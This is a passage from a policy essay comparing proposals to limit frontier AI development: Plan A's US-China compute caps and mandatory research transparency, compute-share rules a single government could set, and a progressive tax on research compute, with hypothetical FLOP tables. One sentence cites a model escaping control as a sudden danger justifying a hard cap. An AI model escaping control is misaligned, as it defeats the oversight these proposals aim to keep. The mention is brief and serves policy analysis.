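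Critics doubt that the two countries could settle such disputes. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A has detailed rules for monitoring and for destroying each other's chips but no procedure for deciding what to allow. In one scene, a Chinese company discovers a promising way for models to learn on the job, American regulators want to ban it, and the two presidents threaten each other until China gives in. The essay argues that neither country would give the other so much power over its economy without clearer rules, and that each would tend to reject any voting rule the other accepted. A Plan A author replied that even this loose arrangement would be better than the present situation, and invited better proposals.

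The essay also questions whether China would want a deal at all, since its models trail American ones by perhaps eight months and it may not expect to lose. The Plan A author conceded that this would weaken China's reason to sign, but added that the United States would have more reason to sign if China were catching up. Either way, permits would be worth so much that a dispute over how to divide them could hold up the whole agreement.

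The Windfall Trust's *The AI labs measure how AI impacts work and suggest solutions* reports that Seb Krier of Google DeepMind considers the plan's central authority over compute and research directions too heavy-handed for experimentation, and doubts that permit revenue could pay for its proposed welfare spending. Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI approves of the plan and calls it the most accelerationist plan yet set out in detail.

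### Publishing every method

In an interview by Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo names "total research transparency" as the plan's second principle, after buying time. Companies would have to publish their algorithms, code and experiments, but model parameters and some training data would stay inside guarded data centres. Outsiders could buy computing time there and experiment on the latest models.

This would largely remove private efficiency leads. Suppose again that the $1 billion developer's methods are three times as efficient as everyone else's. After five years, the $10 million developer would have this share of the leader's effective compute:

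| Cap | Leader keeps its methods secret | All methods public |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 18% | 54% |
| Lowered threefold a year to match the leader's gains | 33% | 100% |
| Rising 1.58-fold a year | 1.8% | 5.5% |

Publication triples the newcomer's share in every case, but it closes the gap only under the declining cap, where the newcomer reaches day-one capability after 1.6 years instead of never. The regulator would also see efficiency gains as they happen and could set the cap more accurately. Under a fixed cap, the newcomer must still wait for cheaper chips, and under the rising cap, the leader's compute advantage keeps growing.

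Transparency would not let newcomers reproduce a closed model trained before the cap with more compute than the cap allows, because they would know how it was trained but could not lawfully repeat the training. Plan A would also ban publishing the parameters of further advanced models, which newcomers could otherwise refine, though one of its authors says the plan would still work without that ban.

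Publication would not spread all algorithmic progress either. Plan A gives a very rough guess that about two-thirds of it would leak under full transparency. If that means two-thirds of a threefold yearly gain on a logarithmic scale, followers would improve about 2.1-fold a year. Cheaper chips would raise this to 2.9-fold in effective compute, so followers below a fixed cap would still fall slightly behind a leader that improves threefold. Private data, which may explain much of the recent progress, would then become the leader's main protection.

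The most serious objection is that secret projects could read the published methods too. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that inspectors could locate 98.5% of existing chips. A project that hid the other 1.5% would have about one sixty-seventh as much hardware as everyone else combined. If it could copy a threefold improvement every year, it would match the others' starting level after 3.8 years. If it had to rely on its own methods, and they improved 1.5-fold a year, it would take 10.4 years.

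The AI Futures Project accepts this leakage and would reduce the danger by slowing algorithmic progress, so that most improvement came from larger training runs on monitored chips. Followers would then have less to copy, and competition would depend more on compute. The chips would also make any later collapse of the deal more dangerous, according to Davidson's dry-tinder argument.

Transparency also weakens the incentive to invent, because a company that must publish its research bears the whole cost and shares the benefit with its rivals. The AI Futures Project wants companies to stop racing for better algorithms, so it welcomes this effect. Newcomers that follow others gain free access to their methods, but a newcomer with little money and a brilliant idea loses its best chance to overtake the leaders.

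### Equal shares of unequal computing

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project also published *How to pace the US frontier*, which proposes simpler rules that one government could impose alone. Companies would have to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research whose results they publish, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Auditors inside the companies would check these shares, and the government would adjust them based on how fast measured capabilities rose. Larsen and Dean's 15% limit on capabilities research is a looser rule of the same kind.

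Because every company faces the same percentages, the ranking by chip holdings stays the same. If the three developers in the running example could perform 10²⁷, 10²⁶ and 10²⁵ FLOP in a year, they could put 5 × 10²⁵, 5 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²³ FLOP into new models. The largest developer would still have a hundred times as much as the smallest, whereas a per-run cap of 10²⁶ FLOP would reduce that advantage to tenfold for any single model. The AI Futures Project sees equal treatment as a protection because a government could not use the rule to punish a company it dislikes.

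Published safety research might narrow the gap somewhat. The project assumes that such work advances capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would. For the richest developer, that is 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP of useful research, a hundred times what the poorest could use on its own. Sharing it would improve the poorest developer's methods but would not let it do a larger training run.

The customer requirement could hurt a newcomer badly. If the government measured shares of the computing actually done, a start-up whose customers use only 7% of its chips could use just 0.5% for new models and would have to leave 90% idle. The proposal applies to frontier companies, so a small start-up might be exempt at first. But once it counted as a frontier company, its allowance for new models would fall from all of its compute to a twentieth.

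Another option in the same proposal would help followers more. It would let companies use AI systems for AI research only if those systems had finished training at least nine months earlier. Leaders would lose the head start they get from using their newest models internally, while a company that relies on older public models would lose little.

A national rule also helps foreign rivals. The project estimates that the United States leads China by about four to eight months, and that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped completely. Fist, Khan and colleagues write in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that any intervention should avoid systematically disadvantaging cautious companies and countries or concentrating power in a few companies. Equal percentages treat domestic companies alike, but they don't fully meet either condition, because they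 slow the country that adopts them and preserve the largest companies' advantage.

### A progressive tax on research compute

A government could narrow that advantage by taxing research compute at rates that rise with the amount used. Each company would pay the tax up to a hard cap on its total research compute, and a separate cap on single training runs would be a backstop against evasion. The tax is meant for harms that grow gradually with capability, and the hard cap for dangers that could arrive suddenly, such as a model that escapes control. The government could tighten or relax the tax and the hard cap as evidence came in.

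Suppose that the first 10²⁵ FLOP of research a year are untaxed, the tax is 50% of the cost from there to 10²⁶, and 200% above that. If the three developers spend their whole budgets on research, they can afford these amounts in FLOP:

| Rule | $1 billion developer | $100 million developer | $10 million developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 10²⁷ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁵ |
| 5% share for everyone | 5 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁴ | 5 × 10²³ |
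| 5% share, smallest developer exempt | 5 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁵ |
| Progressive tax | 3.9 × 10²⁶ | 7 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| Progressive tax and a hard cap of 2 × 10²⁶ | 2 × 10²⁶ | 7 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |

The tax reduces the richest developer's advantage over the poorest from 100-fold to 39-fold, while the hard cap reduces it to 20-fold. The tax also avoids the sudden drop in research compute that an exemption creates, which in the table leaves the $100 million developer with less than the $10 million one.

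A limit on total research also covers the smaller experiments that a per-run cap does not restrict. The tax makes those experiments more expensive and the hard cap limits their number, so a private lead should grow more slowly.

A tax would give the richest companies a strong reason to disguise research as something else. A company could split its work among subsidiaries to stay in the untaxed band, or pay an outside firm to generate training data so that the computing counts as service to a customer. The AI Futures Project would forbid companies to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' data. A tax would need similar rules and have to treat companies under common ownership as one.
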